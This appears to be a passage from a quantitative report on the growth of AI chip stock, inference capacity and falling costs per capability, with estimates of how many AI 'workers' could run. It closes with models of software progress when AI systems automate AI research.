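The stock is the sum of past additions, so its growth rate must move towards the growth rate of additions over time. Suppose the stock was 1 unit at the start of 2025 and companies added 2 units that year, tripling it, as Epoch AI estimates happened. Suppose also that additions grow 2.5-fold each year after that.

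| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added during the year | 2 | 5 | 12.5 | 31.3 |
| Stock at the end of the year | 3 | 8 | 20.5 | 51.8 |
| Growth of the stock | 3-fold | 2.67-fold | 2.56-fold | 2.52-fold |

Each year's additions soon exceed all earlier additions combined, so the stock ends up growing at nearly the same rate as the additions. If companies instead kept adding 2 units a year, the stock would grow by 67 per cent in 2026 and 40 per cent in 2027. For a forecast from 2026 onwards, 2.5-fold is therefore a better starting point than 3.3-fold. It is also the rate that MacAskill and Moorhouse assumed for inference compute.

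### Twenty million of what?

Published totals for the stock of AI chips are hard to compare because some are in chips and others in H100 equivalents. In January 2026, Epoch AI put the total at more than 15 million H100 equivalents. That August, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, citing Epoch AI, reported in the *New York Times* that the world had about 20 million AI chips and was on pace for 200 million by the end of 2028. Later in the article, they give the 200 million figure in H100 equivalents.

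Confusing the number of chips with their computing power makes little difference for past sales. Epoch AI's January data add up to about 21 million chips, or 18 million H100 equivalents, sold since the start of 2022. The two totals are close because many older chips are much weaker than an H100, while the newest are stronger. They will diverge, because one of Nvidia's B300 chips counts as 2.5 H100 equivalents. Broadcom shipped about 65 per cent more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but Epoch AI found that their combined computing power had doubled.

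The January data also leave out most of the fourth quarter of 2025. Filling in the missing weeks at the same rate and correcting the Amazon figure brings the stock to about 20 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. The August figure of 20 million may therefore have been out of date when it appeared, and the true stock was probably above 30 million by then.

This affects the projection for 2028. A stock of 20 million in August 2026, doubling every nine months, would reach roughly 180 million by the end of 2028, close to the published 200 million. But if the stock had already reached 20 million at the end of 2025, the growth in the table above would take it to about 345 million. So the published projection seems to be based on either a marked slowdown or a starting stock that is too low.

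A forecast made before most of this growth has held up fairly well. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) estimated the supply of AI chips for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a leading company has superintelligent AI by the end of 2027. He expected chip efficiency to improve 1.35-fold a year and chip production to grow 1.65-fold, for a combined growth in computing power of about 2.25-fold a year. He projected 18 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, 40 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027. Starting from 20 million at the end of 2025, the growth rate in the table gives 53 million at the end of 2026 and 137 million at the end of 2027. So far, chip supply has grown at least as fast as the scenario required.

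### Why memory bandwidth matters for agents

The usual limit on long agent tasks is *memory bandwidth*, the speed at which chips can fetch data from their memory. Stewart reports that the total bandwidth of the world's AI chips grew 4.1-fold a year and reached about 70 million terabytes a second by the end of 2025.

A language model can read a whole prompt at once, but it writes one token at a time, and for every token the chips have to fetch the model's parameters from memory again. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. At half a byte each, the parameters take up 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips can move at most 576 terabytes a second, so each pass through the parameters takes just under a thousandth of a second.

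Agents on the same rack can share that pass, but each also needs its own cache. A cache for 8,000 tokens takes about 280 megabytes, and one for 128,000 tokens takes about 4.5 gigabytes. When about 110 agents each have a 128,000-token cache, the rack has to move as much data for the caches as for the entire model. An agent that has worked on a project for hours therefore costs much more to run than a chatbot answering a short question.

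Reading a very long prompt from scratch takes a lot of arithmetic and comparatively little data movement, so arithmetic can still be the limit. Epoch AI models every request as if it started from scratch. An agent that keeps its cache between steps skips most of that reading and spends its time writing, where bandwidth is the limit. This may be why capacity to run agents recently grew so much faster than raw compute. Capacity can't outgrow raw compute indefinitely, because eventually the arithmetic units will have no idle time left. For a fixed model and a fixed length of text, Epoch AI expects capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year.

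Epoch AI also estimated how many tokens the world's 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips could generate at the end of 2025 if they all ran Kimi K2.6. These chips made up about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Kimi K2.6 is about as capable as GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index, so the last column uses GPT-5's rate on METR's tasks, 800,000 to 8 million tokens per working day, to convert tokens into an equivalent number of workers.

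| Text read per request | Tokens written per second | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 216 million to 2.2 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 65 to 650 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 5 to 54 million |

The conversion assumes that Kimi K2.6 needs as many tokens as GPT-5 for the same work, which may not be true. The lower two rows are the relevant ones for agents, since a typical request from a coding agent contains about 25,000 tokens and long sessions reach several hundred thousand. The workforce in the third row is one-twelfth the size of that in the second, with the same number of chips. At 2.5-fold growth per year, the stock takes nearly three years to grow by a factor of 12.

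### Training, experiments and inference

Developers use only part of their compute to run models for customers. OpenAI used more than half of its compute for research and training in 2024 and about half in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Over the same two years, OpenAI's total compute grew about 17-fold, to 1.7 million H100 equivalents. The share left for inference rose, so inference compute must have grown even faster. That share was about half in 2025, so it can at most double.

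Developers use most of their research compute for experiments, data generation and abandoned attempts rather than for the final training run that produces the finished model. Stewart reports that the final runs of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, took less than 30 per cent of their research and development compute spending, and that Epoch AI had found a similar pattern at OpenAI. If half of a developer's compute goes to research and less than 30 per cent of that half to the final run, the final run takes less than 15 per cent of the total. An estimate of the AI workforce based only on the chips used for that run would then leave out most of the chips available to the developer.

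The largest training runs have been growing faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has risen fivefold a year since 2020, twice the growth rate of chip sales since 2024. Developers can sustain this growth for a while by training for longer or using a larger share of their chips for one run, but both have limits. In the meantime, chips used for large training runs are unavailable for inference.

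Dean forecasts that in 2027 the leading developer will spend about 35 per cent of its compute on experiments, 20 per cent on generating training data, and only 5 to 10 per cent on running AI systems that do research. It would therefore run far fewer of these systems than its total compute could support.

### What could slow the supply

The supply of high-bandwidth memory and of packaging, the step that joins this memory to the processor, limited AI chip production in 2025. Stewart reports that the four largest designers of AI chips used around 90 per cent of the world's supply of both, but only 12 per cent of advanced processor production. These shares depend on the same chip counts as the stock estimates, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that errors in those counts carry through, but the gap is too large for such errors to explain. AI companies could outbid phone makers for processor production,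 but they have almost nobody left to outbid for memory and packaging, so suppliers have to build new capacity to make more AI chips.

Dean expected that capacity to grow about twofold a year, but lowered his estimate to 1.65-fold because newer chips are harder to make. After 2027, he expects processor production to fall short as well, which would cut growth in chip output to 1.25-fold. If each generation of chips kept improving at the old rate, additions would then grow about 1.7-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold.

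Power is a less immediate limit, partly because newer chips do more computing per watt. OpenAI's reported power capacity works out at about 1.9 kilowatts per H100 equivalent at the end of 2023 and 1.1 kilowatts two years later. At the later rate, 200 million H100 equivalents would need 220 gigawatts. Dean expects the rate to fall to 0.55 kilowatts in 2027, which would reduce the total to 110 gigawatts. Satariano and colleagues cite an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that data centres worldwide used 64 gigawatts in 2025 and will use four times as much by the end of 2030. There may be enough power for 200 million H100 equivalents in time, but only if chips keep becoming more efficient.

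A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so most of the sites that will hold the chips of late 2028 must be under construction by the end of 2026. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest site in November 2026 had 1.5 million H100 equivalents, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If Hyperion sets the next record, the doubling time will have lengthened to about 11 months.

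Money could run short sooner than electricity. According to *Trends in AI*, a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 1.49 times as much performance each year. To add 2.5 times as much compute every year, companies therefore have to increase their spending about 1.7-fold annually. Their spending is currently growing faster than that. Satariano and colleagues report that Goldman Sachs expects five large American companies to spend about $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, up from roughly $400 billion. But to sustain 1.7-fold growth, the same companies would have to spend about $3.5 trillion in 2029.

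The market research firm IDC forecasts slower growth than Goldman Sachs. It expects worldwide investment in AI infrastructure to rise from $318 billion in 2025 to just over $1 trillion by 2029, or about a third more each year. The two firms evidently count different kinds of spending, so only their growth rates are comparable. At IDC's rate, and with the same improvement in chips, additions to computing power would about double each year. After four years, yearly additions would be 40 per cent of what 2.5-fold growth would give. The economist Philippe Aghion, also quoted in the article, warns that earlier technological revolutions produced bubbles that burst.

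### Tokens in use

The best public evidence of how much people use AI is the number of tokens that companies process. In May 2026, Epoch AI cited a recent claim by Google that it was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second, or about 3.2 quadrillion a month. Epoch AI also cited an estimate by the publication Exponential View that all providers together were processing about 5 billion a second.

Epoch AI estimates that both figures grow around tenfold a year, but the growth in Google's seems to have slowed. Google reported 980 trillion tokens a month in July 2025, and its count grew about 3.3-fold over the next ten months, or roughly fourfold a year. That is close to the 3.4-fold growth in the capacity to serve a fixed model.

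The number of tokens processed can grow tenfold without the AI workforce growing tenfold. If tokens grow three times as fast as computing capacity, either providers have put idle chips to use or the average token takes much less computation. Idle chips can be put to use only once, so if tokens keep outpacing capacity for several years, the reason must be that each token takes less computation.

Google's token count very likely includes the text that its models read as well as what they write. At each step of an agent's work, the model needs everything that came before. If an agent takes 100 steps, reading 25,000 tokens and writing 1,000 each time, the provider can count 2.6 million tokens although the model wrote only 100,000. Most of that reading takes little compute, because the chips keep results from earlier steps in a cache. Epoch AI assumes that 80 per cent of what coding agents read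 is billed at the lower price for cached text.

The amount of work in the total of 5 billion tokens a second therefore depends heavily on how people use the models. If models read 8,000 tokens for every 1,000 they write, they write about 560 million tokens a second. If they read 25,000, they write 190 million, and if they read 128,000, only 39 million. A shift from short questions to long agent sessions could raise the token count 14-fold without models writing any more text.

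Smaller models make tokens cheaper too. If Google answers searches with a model that needs a tenth of the compute per token, it can serve ten times as many tokens on the same chips. This enlarges the AI workforce only for tasks that the small model can do as well as its predecessor. Published totals lump all models together, so nobody outside the companies can tell the difference. (Prices for a given capability have been falling quickly, which is a better guide to this factor than token counts are.)

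Tokens per task can also rise. If a provider processes ten times as many tokens but its models use five times as many on each task, they complete only twice as many tasks. Using more tokens per task may be worthwhile because it lets models do harder work, but the additional tokens then raise the capability level instead of adding workers at the old one.

Figures from individual companies are easier to interpret because at least the kind of work is known. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. Epoch AI calculates that this is about 1 million written tokens per employee per day, assuming that models read 25 tokens for each one they write. At GPT-5's rate on METR's tasks, that equals 0.125 to 1.25 human-equivalent workers per employee. Some of Apple's software engineers may reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens, enough for about 5 million written tokens from Claude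 Opus 4.7, a much more expensive model than Kimi K2.6. This would give each engineer 0.6 to 6 AI workers. Both calculations assume that all the tokens produce useful work, which neither company has shown.

About 14 million software developers used AI every day in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that if all of them used it as heavily as Meta's staff, they would need about 200 million output tokens a second. If each could spend Apple's $300 a day on Kimi K2.6, they would need 4 billion. The Blackwell chips of late 2025 could have supplied the lower amount, even for sessions with 128,000 tokens of text, but only about an eighth of the higher one. Epoch AI concludes that compute will probably run short soon, especially for agents, and notes that Anthropic has already reduced its customers' quotas at peak hours. It expects companies to respond by reserving the largest models for the most valuable work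 and serving everyone else with smaller ones.

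## The falling cost of a fixed capability, and the combined growth rate

Outsiders can't see how much compute an AI worker needs, but developers publish prices, and research groups keep running the same benchmarks on new models. If the cheapest way to reach a certain score cost $10 a year ago and costs $1 now, the work takes fewer operations, or operations have become cheaper, or sellers have cut their profit margins. Most estimates of how quickly AI workers get cheaper start from a price fall like this one and try to separate the causes.

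### From benchmark scores to a yearly rate

The usual method is to choose a score on a benchmark, find the cheapest model that reaches it at each date, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of those prices. The slope gives the yearly fall in price. If the cheapest price went from $10 to $3.16 in six months and to $1 in twelve, the fall would be tenfold a year.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, used a version of this method that handles all the scores on a benchmark at once. They took token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 from archived web pages of Artificial Analysis. They multiplied these by the number of tokens each model had used when Epoch AI tested it, which gives the cost of running the whole benchmark. Then they estimated

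**log(cost) = *a* + *b* × logit(score) + *c* × time**

The logit of a score *s* is ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)). It stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent, so an improvement from 90 to 95 per cent counts for more than one from 50 to 55. The main quantity, *c*, is the yearly change in the logarithm of the cost at a fixed score. A *c* of −1.67, for example, means the cost falls 5.3-fold a year. The main estimates leave out any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one, since a buyer who cared only about score and price would never choose it.

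| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year. The bug-fixing benchmark is the closest of the three to paid work, but it has the weakest evidence, because the estimate is based on 13 data points and its interval includes a price rise. With all models included, even those that an earlier model had beaten, the falls shrink to 3.8-fold, 7-fold and 1.6-fold.

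### Tokens or finished work

An earlier study by Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI, which tracked the price per token of models at a fixed level of performance, found much faster price declines. Epoch AI reports drops of tenfold or more between April 2023 and March 2025. The rate varied widely with the benchmark and the score. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives the range as 9-fold to 900-fold a year, and *The AI price collapse has only just begun* (2026), a page by the investment firm N47, gives the median as 50-fold.

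Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their rates are so much lower. Their data start a year later, so they exclude the first price cuts in a very young market. Their data also cover almost ten times as many models per benchmark. Finally, the researchers count the tokens that a model uses, whereas token prices alone don't include the extra cost of long reasoning.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) includes a case where the error goes the other way. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. The cost of the score fell only about threefold in those eight months, or about fivefold a year, so the price per token must have risen nearly threefold. Anyone following token prices would have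 concluded that AI was getting more expensive. If OpenAI's prices followed its costs, the same chips could run the test only about three times as often in December as in April, even though it needed nearly nine times fewer tokens.

In *The plunging price of thought* (2026), Roodman and Luke Emberson also count the tokens used. Their report for Epoch AI covers five benchmarks with data from 2023 onwards: GPQA Diamond, OTIS Mock AIME, FrontierMath, and two sets of game puzzles, one of them on chess. The cost of reaching a fixed score fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026) break this down by subject in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. The cost fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for the game puzzles.

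In their best-known example, the cost of scoring 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond fell 725-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3 to four hundredths of a cent with GPT-5.6 Luna. The example is far from typical, because that is a fall of at least 80-fold a year, six times their average rate.

### A slower fall across the market

Zhu's estimate is lower than all of these. He matched about 21,000 list prices to a capability scale he built from 64 benchmarks, then estimated how much the price of a token falls each month at a fixed capability. Statisticians use this method, called a *hedonic* index, for products such as computers whose quality improves each year. From January 2025 to July 2026, the quality-adjusted price fell by about 40 per cent a year, or a factor of about 1.7.

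A hedonic index covers the whole market, including many listings that no careful buyer would choose. The studies of fixed scores follow the cheapest model that reaches a given score, which is closer to what an AI workforce would run on. But Zhu also tracked the cheapest listing above a fixed level of capability, and its price also fell slowly, by a factor of 1.6 a year for models better than the January 2025 median and 2.3 a year for models better than three-quarters of those on sale at the time.

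Part of the disagreement comes from the unit of measurement. Zhu's main results are prices per token, which would not have shown any of the saving in the FrontierMath case. The estimate also depends on how models are weighted by usage. For 56 models with public usage records from 2025, the same type of index fell 7-fold a year, and more than 20-fold when Zhu gave popular models more weight. Both figures have wide uncertainty intervals and cover only the traffic of one marketplace, OpenRouter.

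The result also depends on the months included. Sellers seldom cut the price of an existing model, so prices fall mainly when new models arrive. Half of the total decline in Zhu's index came in February and September 2025, when DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and the small versions of GPT-5 entered his data. If the series starts in February 2025, after that month's drop, the yearly fall is 35 per cent. If it runs to August 2026, the fall is 52 per cent, although Zhu distrusts that month's figure because he had to change his source of prices. Between January and July 2026, the index didn't fall.

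Businesses started paying less per token during 2026. American firms paid $1.15 per million tokens in March and 68 cents by September, according to data from Ramp, a corporate spending platform (Fortune, 2026). At that rate, the price would fall almost threefold in a year. But the share of usage going to frontier models dropped from 53 to 45 per cent between early August and September, so some of the saving came from buying weaker models.

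Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task, but could not establish that it had fallen. All twelve of his intervals include zero. This is weak evidence against the faster estimates, because his token counts come from a single measurement in summer 2026, which he applied to every earlier month, and cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Emberson and Roodman's data.

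The lowest cost of finished work on the market is the right measure for estimating the size of an AI workforce, so the estimates of 5- to 13-fold are more useful here than Zhu's 1.7-fold. His results are still a good reason to distrust any rate from a short period, because a study that began just before one cheap model was released and ended just after another would find a very steep fall.

### What else is in a price

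A fall in price overstates the gain in software efficiency if chips got cheaper at the same time. Gundlach and colleagues removed the effect of cheaper hardware by dividing their rates by about 1.43, the factor by which hardware performance per dollar improves each year.

Prices can also fall because profit margins shrink. A developer that is the only seller might charge $10 for a task that costs it $2 to run, then drop the price to $2 when a rival appears. The customer pays a fifth as much, but the chips do the same number of tasks as before. To exclude such effects, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open models. Any company with suitable chips can sell access to an open model, so its price should stay near the cost of running it. On GPQA Diamond, the price of open models fell 4.6-fold a year, almost as fast as the 5.3-fold for the full sample. On the mathematics benchmark, it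 fell 4.7-fold a year, compared with 11.7-fold for the full sample, which suggests that competition caused much of the full sample's fall there.

After both adjustments, software efficiency rises 3.2-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 3.3-fold a year on the mathematics benchmark. Each estimate is based on 35 or fewer data points, and their intervals run from about 1.4-fold to nearly 8-fold. The adjustment for margins is also incomplete. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, notes that investors have covered large losses at AI companies. If developers sell below cost and their losses grow, prices fall faster than costs do.

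The benchmarks may exaggerate the gains. When questions leak into a model's training data, a small, cheap model can learn the answers and match a large one's score without being able to do the same work. Zhu tested nine of the ten benchmarks that anchor his scale. On six of them, models from different years scored differently than their general ability would predict, which is consistent with such leaks. Leaving out those six barely changed the ranking of the models, but it changed the distances between them and so lowered the estimated rate. The yearly fall shrank from 1.7-fold to 1.4-fold in his main version of the index, and from 2.4-fold to 1.5-fold in another. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, Emberson and Roodman acknowledge the same risk and caution that good benchmark results are not the same as useful work.

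Epoch AI adds that small distilled models do especially well on benchmarks but tend to be brittle elsewhere. An AI workforce made up of such models could be large in number but fail on unusual cases. Nobody has yet measured how much more slowly costs fall for work that no developer could have trained a model to do.

### Cheaper to train, cheaper to run

Some estimates of software progress measure how much the compute needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen. Forecasters sometimes use such a figure directly to calculate how many copies can run, which usually gives too high a number.

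Under the Chinchilla rule described earlier, the best size for a model grows with the square root of its training compute. If better algorithms cut the training compute needed for some score 16-fold, the developer would train a model with a quarter of the parameters, and each token would take a quarter of the operations. The gain in running efficiency is therefore the square root of the gain in training efficiency. This is only a rough guide, because developers often train small models for much longer than the rule implies, since small models are cheap to run.

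Many improvements make a model cheaper to run but not to train. In *speculative decoding*, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so the chips fetch the large model's parameters less often. Other methods compress the cache stored in memory for each conversation. Developers can also train a model to reason more briefly, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to Epoch AI. Prices are the better starting point here, despite their faults, because they reflect all of these savings, while estimates of training efficiency miss most of them.

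### Counting better chips only once

Better chips are part of the reason the price of a fixed capability falls and the compute stock grows. A forecaster who multiplies the two rates therefore counts better chips twice.

Suppose companies spend the same amount on chips this year as last year, and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing power. Epoch AI (2026) finds this gain on average, though it comes in spurts as buyers move to each new generation of chips. Suppose also that new software doubles the work that each operation yields. The same budget then supports about three times as many AI workers (1.49 × 2), and the price of each falls to about a third. Multiplying this threefold price fall by the 1.49-fold growth in compute would give growth of almost 4.5-fold, which is too high by a factor of 1.49 because it counts the hardware gain twice. Repeating the mistake for three years would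 make the estimate more than three times too high.

There are two correct pairs. Growth in compute goes with gains in software efficiency, and growth in spending goes with falls in price.

MacAskill and Moorhouse get 25-fold growth by multiplying 2.5-fold growth in compute by a tenfold gain in efficiency. Tenfold is close to the upper end of the price declines that Gundlach and colleagues found, but those declines include the effect of better chips. Without that effect, the efficiency gain would be 6.7-fold and the total about 17-fold.

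Faster memory creates a less obvious version of the problem. The capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, much more than peak computing power. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* attributes most of the gap to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which supplied about 73 per cent of the agent capacity but only half of the peak computing power. Multiplying 4.6 by a software gain of 3 could count part of the benefit of faster memory twice, because Gundlach and colleagues removed only a general trend in chip performance per dollar. If faster memory lowered prices by more than that trend implies, the extra saving is still in their figure for software.

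Growth of 4.6-fold is unlikely to last. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, so growth in total capacity must slow towards that rate. Epoch AI also estimates that Nvidia's next platform, the VR200, will have about 2.2 times the agent capacity of a GB300, a much smaller step than the eightfold increase from the H200 to the GB300.

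### Two routes to a combined rate

Quarterly chip sales have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or 3.3-fold if the average includes the rush of 2023. Software efficiency has grown a little over threefold a year, based on the open models in Gundlach and colleagues' data. Dividing Epoch AI's rough figure of a 5- to 10-fold yearly fall in costs by the 1.49-fold gain in chips gives a second estimate for software of 3.4- to 6.7-fold. That range still includes any fall in profit margins, so sixfold is a reasonable upper value. The table multiplies growth in chip sales by growth in software efficiency, assuming that the share of chips running models stays the same.

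| | Efficiency grows 3-fold | Efficiency grows 6-fold |
|---|---|---|
| **Compute grows 2.5-fold** | 7.5-fold | 15-fold |
| **Compute grows 3.3-fold** | 10-fold | 20-fold |

By this method, the AI workforce at a fixed capability level grows about 8- to 20-fold a year, or doubles every three to four months. The upper row, which shows the slower growth since 2024, is the better guide to the next few years.

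The combined growth rate can also be estimated from spending. The Goldman Sachs forecast mentioned earlier predicts that five large American companies will spend about 1.9 times as much on AI infrastructure in 2026 as in 2025. If the cost of a fixed capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year, the AI workforce that this money can support grows 9- to 19-fold. Infrastructure spending is a crude measure here because it includes buildings and power equipment, and because it pays for new capacity, while the price of AI work depends on the cost of all capacity, old and new.

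The close match between the two results is weaker confirmation than it appears, because the two methods share most of their evidence. The upper value for efficiency came from dividing a price fall by the improvement in chips. The comparison therefore mainly tests whether the spending and chip data are consistent with the growth in compute. They are, since 1.9 times as much money, with each dollar buying 1.49 times as much compute, buys 2.8 times as much compute in total, which is between 2.5 and 3.3.

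In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate a similar rate for the United States. They find that spending on AI compute grew by over 140 per cent a year (2.4-fold) in 2024 and 2025, raw compute by over 200 per cent (3-fold), and quality-adjusted AI output by over 2,000 per cent (21-fold). Dividing the growth in output by the growth in compute implies a sevenfold gain in efficiency, and dividing it by the growth in spending implies that quality-adjusted prices fell nearly ninefold. Both figures are near the top of the ranges used here, but Korinek and McKelvey count the training of new models as output, as well as the work models do for users. They also use price data to adjust for quality, so their estimate is a useful check on the arithmetic but adds little independent evidence about prices.

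A single company's AI workforce can grow faster than the world's, but only while the company's share of the world's chips is rising. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute triples each year and that Anthropic's quadruples, from $433 million in the whole of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. With the price of a given capability falling 5- to 10-fold a year, the AI workforce that such a company could pay for would grow 15- to 40-fold a year.

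These rates all describe work that resembles a benchmark, with clear questions and answers that a computer can check. They also come from a period when people directed nearly all the research that made AI cheaper. The efficiency factor could change if AI systems did this research themselves, or if new ideas ran short.

### What the extreme estimates would imply

Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million digital workers at OpenAI in 2025 is very uncertain, but it is a convenient starting point for comparing the price studies. The table assumes that spending grows 1.9-fold a year and that the cost of GPT-5's level of ability keeps falling at the rate shown.

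| Yearly price fall | Yearly growth in workers | Workers after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold (Zhu, whole market) | 3.2-fold | 70 million |
| 5-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, lower value) | 9.5-fold | 630 million |
| 10-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, upper value) | 19-fold | 2.5 billion |
| 13-fold (Roodman and Bye) | 25-fold | 4.3 billion |
| 50-fold (median for token prices) | 95-fold | 63 billion |
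| 900-fold (steepest fall in token prices) | 1,710-fold | 20 trillion |

At the 50-fold rate, one company could run almost eight AI workers for every person alive by 2027. At the steepest rate, it could run thousands per person. These price falls are real, but they were measured for particular scores over short periods, so they are a poor basis for projections over several years. A 900-fold fall probably has more to do with how overpriced the first model to reach a score was than with how fast software improves.

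The fall in costs will also run into limits. Epoch AI argues that a model below some number of parameters is probably too small to act as a capable general agent, however well its developer distils it. Nobody knows where that limit is. Once models at a given capability level reach it, further savings have to come from better chips or shorter reasoning.

### Fastest in the first year

The cost of a capability level falls fastest just after a model first reaches it. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the cost of reaching the highest range of scores on GPQA Diamond fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold. Roodman and Bye report that the cost of a newly reached score falls by 66 per cent a quarter, or 75-fold a year, and that two years later it falls by 32 per cent a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. The pattern is an average, and it appears clearly in only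 three of the five benchmarks, according to Pplware.

One technical reason is that developers often first reach a capability level with a model that reasons at great length, then distil it into a smaller one. Later savings are harder to find because developers have already made the easy ones.

If the rate of decline slows steadily over the two years between Roodman and Bye's figures and then stays constant, a new capability level would develop like this, again with spending growing 1.9-fold a year:

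| Year after a model first reaches the level | Price fall | Growth in workers |
|---|---|---|
| First | 37-fold | 71-fold |
| Second | 9-fold | 18-fold |
| Third | 4.7-fold | 9-fold |

A small first workforce could therefore become a large one within a year or two. The chips OpenAI had in 2025 could have run 19,000 AI workers that each needed a billion tokens a day. At the rates in the table, that number would pass a million after one year and 20 million after two.

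The estimate of first-year growth is probably too high. Roodman and Bye suggest that part of the early fall in price comes from competition removing a premium, and Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* also says that prices can fall more than production costs do. If the first seller charged five times its costs and competition removed the whole premium within a year, the cost of running a worker would fall about 7-fold instead of 37-fold. The workforce would then grow 14-fold, still well within the range of 8- to 20-fold.

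The philosopher Toby Ord is less optimistic about costs. He argues that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, improves models mainly by teaching them to make use of longer outputs. The developer pays for training once, but longer outputs add to the cost of every use. Epoch AI agrees that this can make a new ability expensive at first, but disputes that it stays expensive. If it initially cost $50,000 for an AI to copy a complex web application, and the price fell tenfold each year, it would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

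Ord's argument is stronger for the newest models. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the cost of reaching any fixed score fell. On GPQA Diamond, they associate about half of the measured progress with higher spending per question. If the cost of using the best model triples each year while total spending grows 1.9-fold, the number of copies that can run at launch falls by more than a third each year.

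Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compares the cost of agents with the cost of people, which makes the increase look less serious. Longer tasks cost more, but they would also take a person longer, and the long tasks that models complete are not especially expensive relative to human pay. However, models fail most of the longest tasks and probably succeed on the cheaper ones, so the comparison leaves out much of the work that would need the most compute. Redwood Research replies that only successes extend the length of task that AI can do, so their cost is what matters. That is a fair way to judge whether progress is affordable, but it is less useful for estimating how many AI workers could take on the full range of long tasks, including the ones that models now fail.

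## Growth when AI systems improve AI

If AI systems took over the research that lets AI run on less computing power, their improvements would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who could then find further improvements. Whether this growth accelerates depends on how quickly the number of researchers grows compared with how quickly the remaining improvements get harder to find.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) illustrate this with a fixed set of chips that can at first run one AI researcher. The researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double software efficiency, so after two months the chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, two researchers need three months for the first of these and four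 researchers need four and a half months for the second. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, two researchers finish in a month and a half, and each later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. In theory, infinitely many doublings would then fit into eight months. In reality, some limit would stop the process first, though perhaps only after enormous gains.

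The mathematician I. J. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion" of this kind in 1965, and economists later developed equations to model it. Charles Jones published a model in 1995 in which ideas get harder to find. In 2017, he and two colleagues worked out the conditions under which automation could make growth accelerate. Davidson's 2023 report was an early attempt to formally model AI takeoff, with compute as the central input.

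### When each doubling comes faster

Most recent models use some version of this equation, in which the sign ^ marks a power:

**growth rate of A = a × R^λ × A^(−β)**

*A* is software efficiency, *R* is research effort, and *a* is a constant that sets the starting pace. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much adding researchers in parallel speeds up progress. At λ = 1, doubling effort doubles the growth rate. At λ = 0.6, it raises the growth rate only 1.5-fold, because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. At β = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by 29 per cent if effort stays the same.

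Once AI does all the research, effort is proportional to the number of AI researchers, which is efficiency times the compute, *C*, that they run on. Putting *A* × *C* in place of *R* gives

**growth rate of A = a × C^λ × A^(λ − β)**

With fixed compute, efficiency growth speeds up if the ratio λ/β is above 1. This ratio, called the returns to research (*r*), is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, *r* is 1.2. Each doubling of efficiency then raises the growth rate by 7 per cent (2^0.1), so the next doubling takes 93 per cent as long. If β were 0.75, *r* would be 0.8 and each doubling would take 11 per cent longer than the last.

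Progress can speed up gradually even when *r* is above 1. If each doubling of efficiency takes 93 per cent as long as the one before, efficiency has to double ten times, a thousandfold gain, before progress is twice as fast as at the start. That would take almost five years if the first doubling took seven and a half months, which is roughly the current pace.

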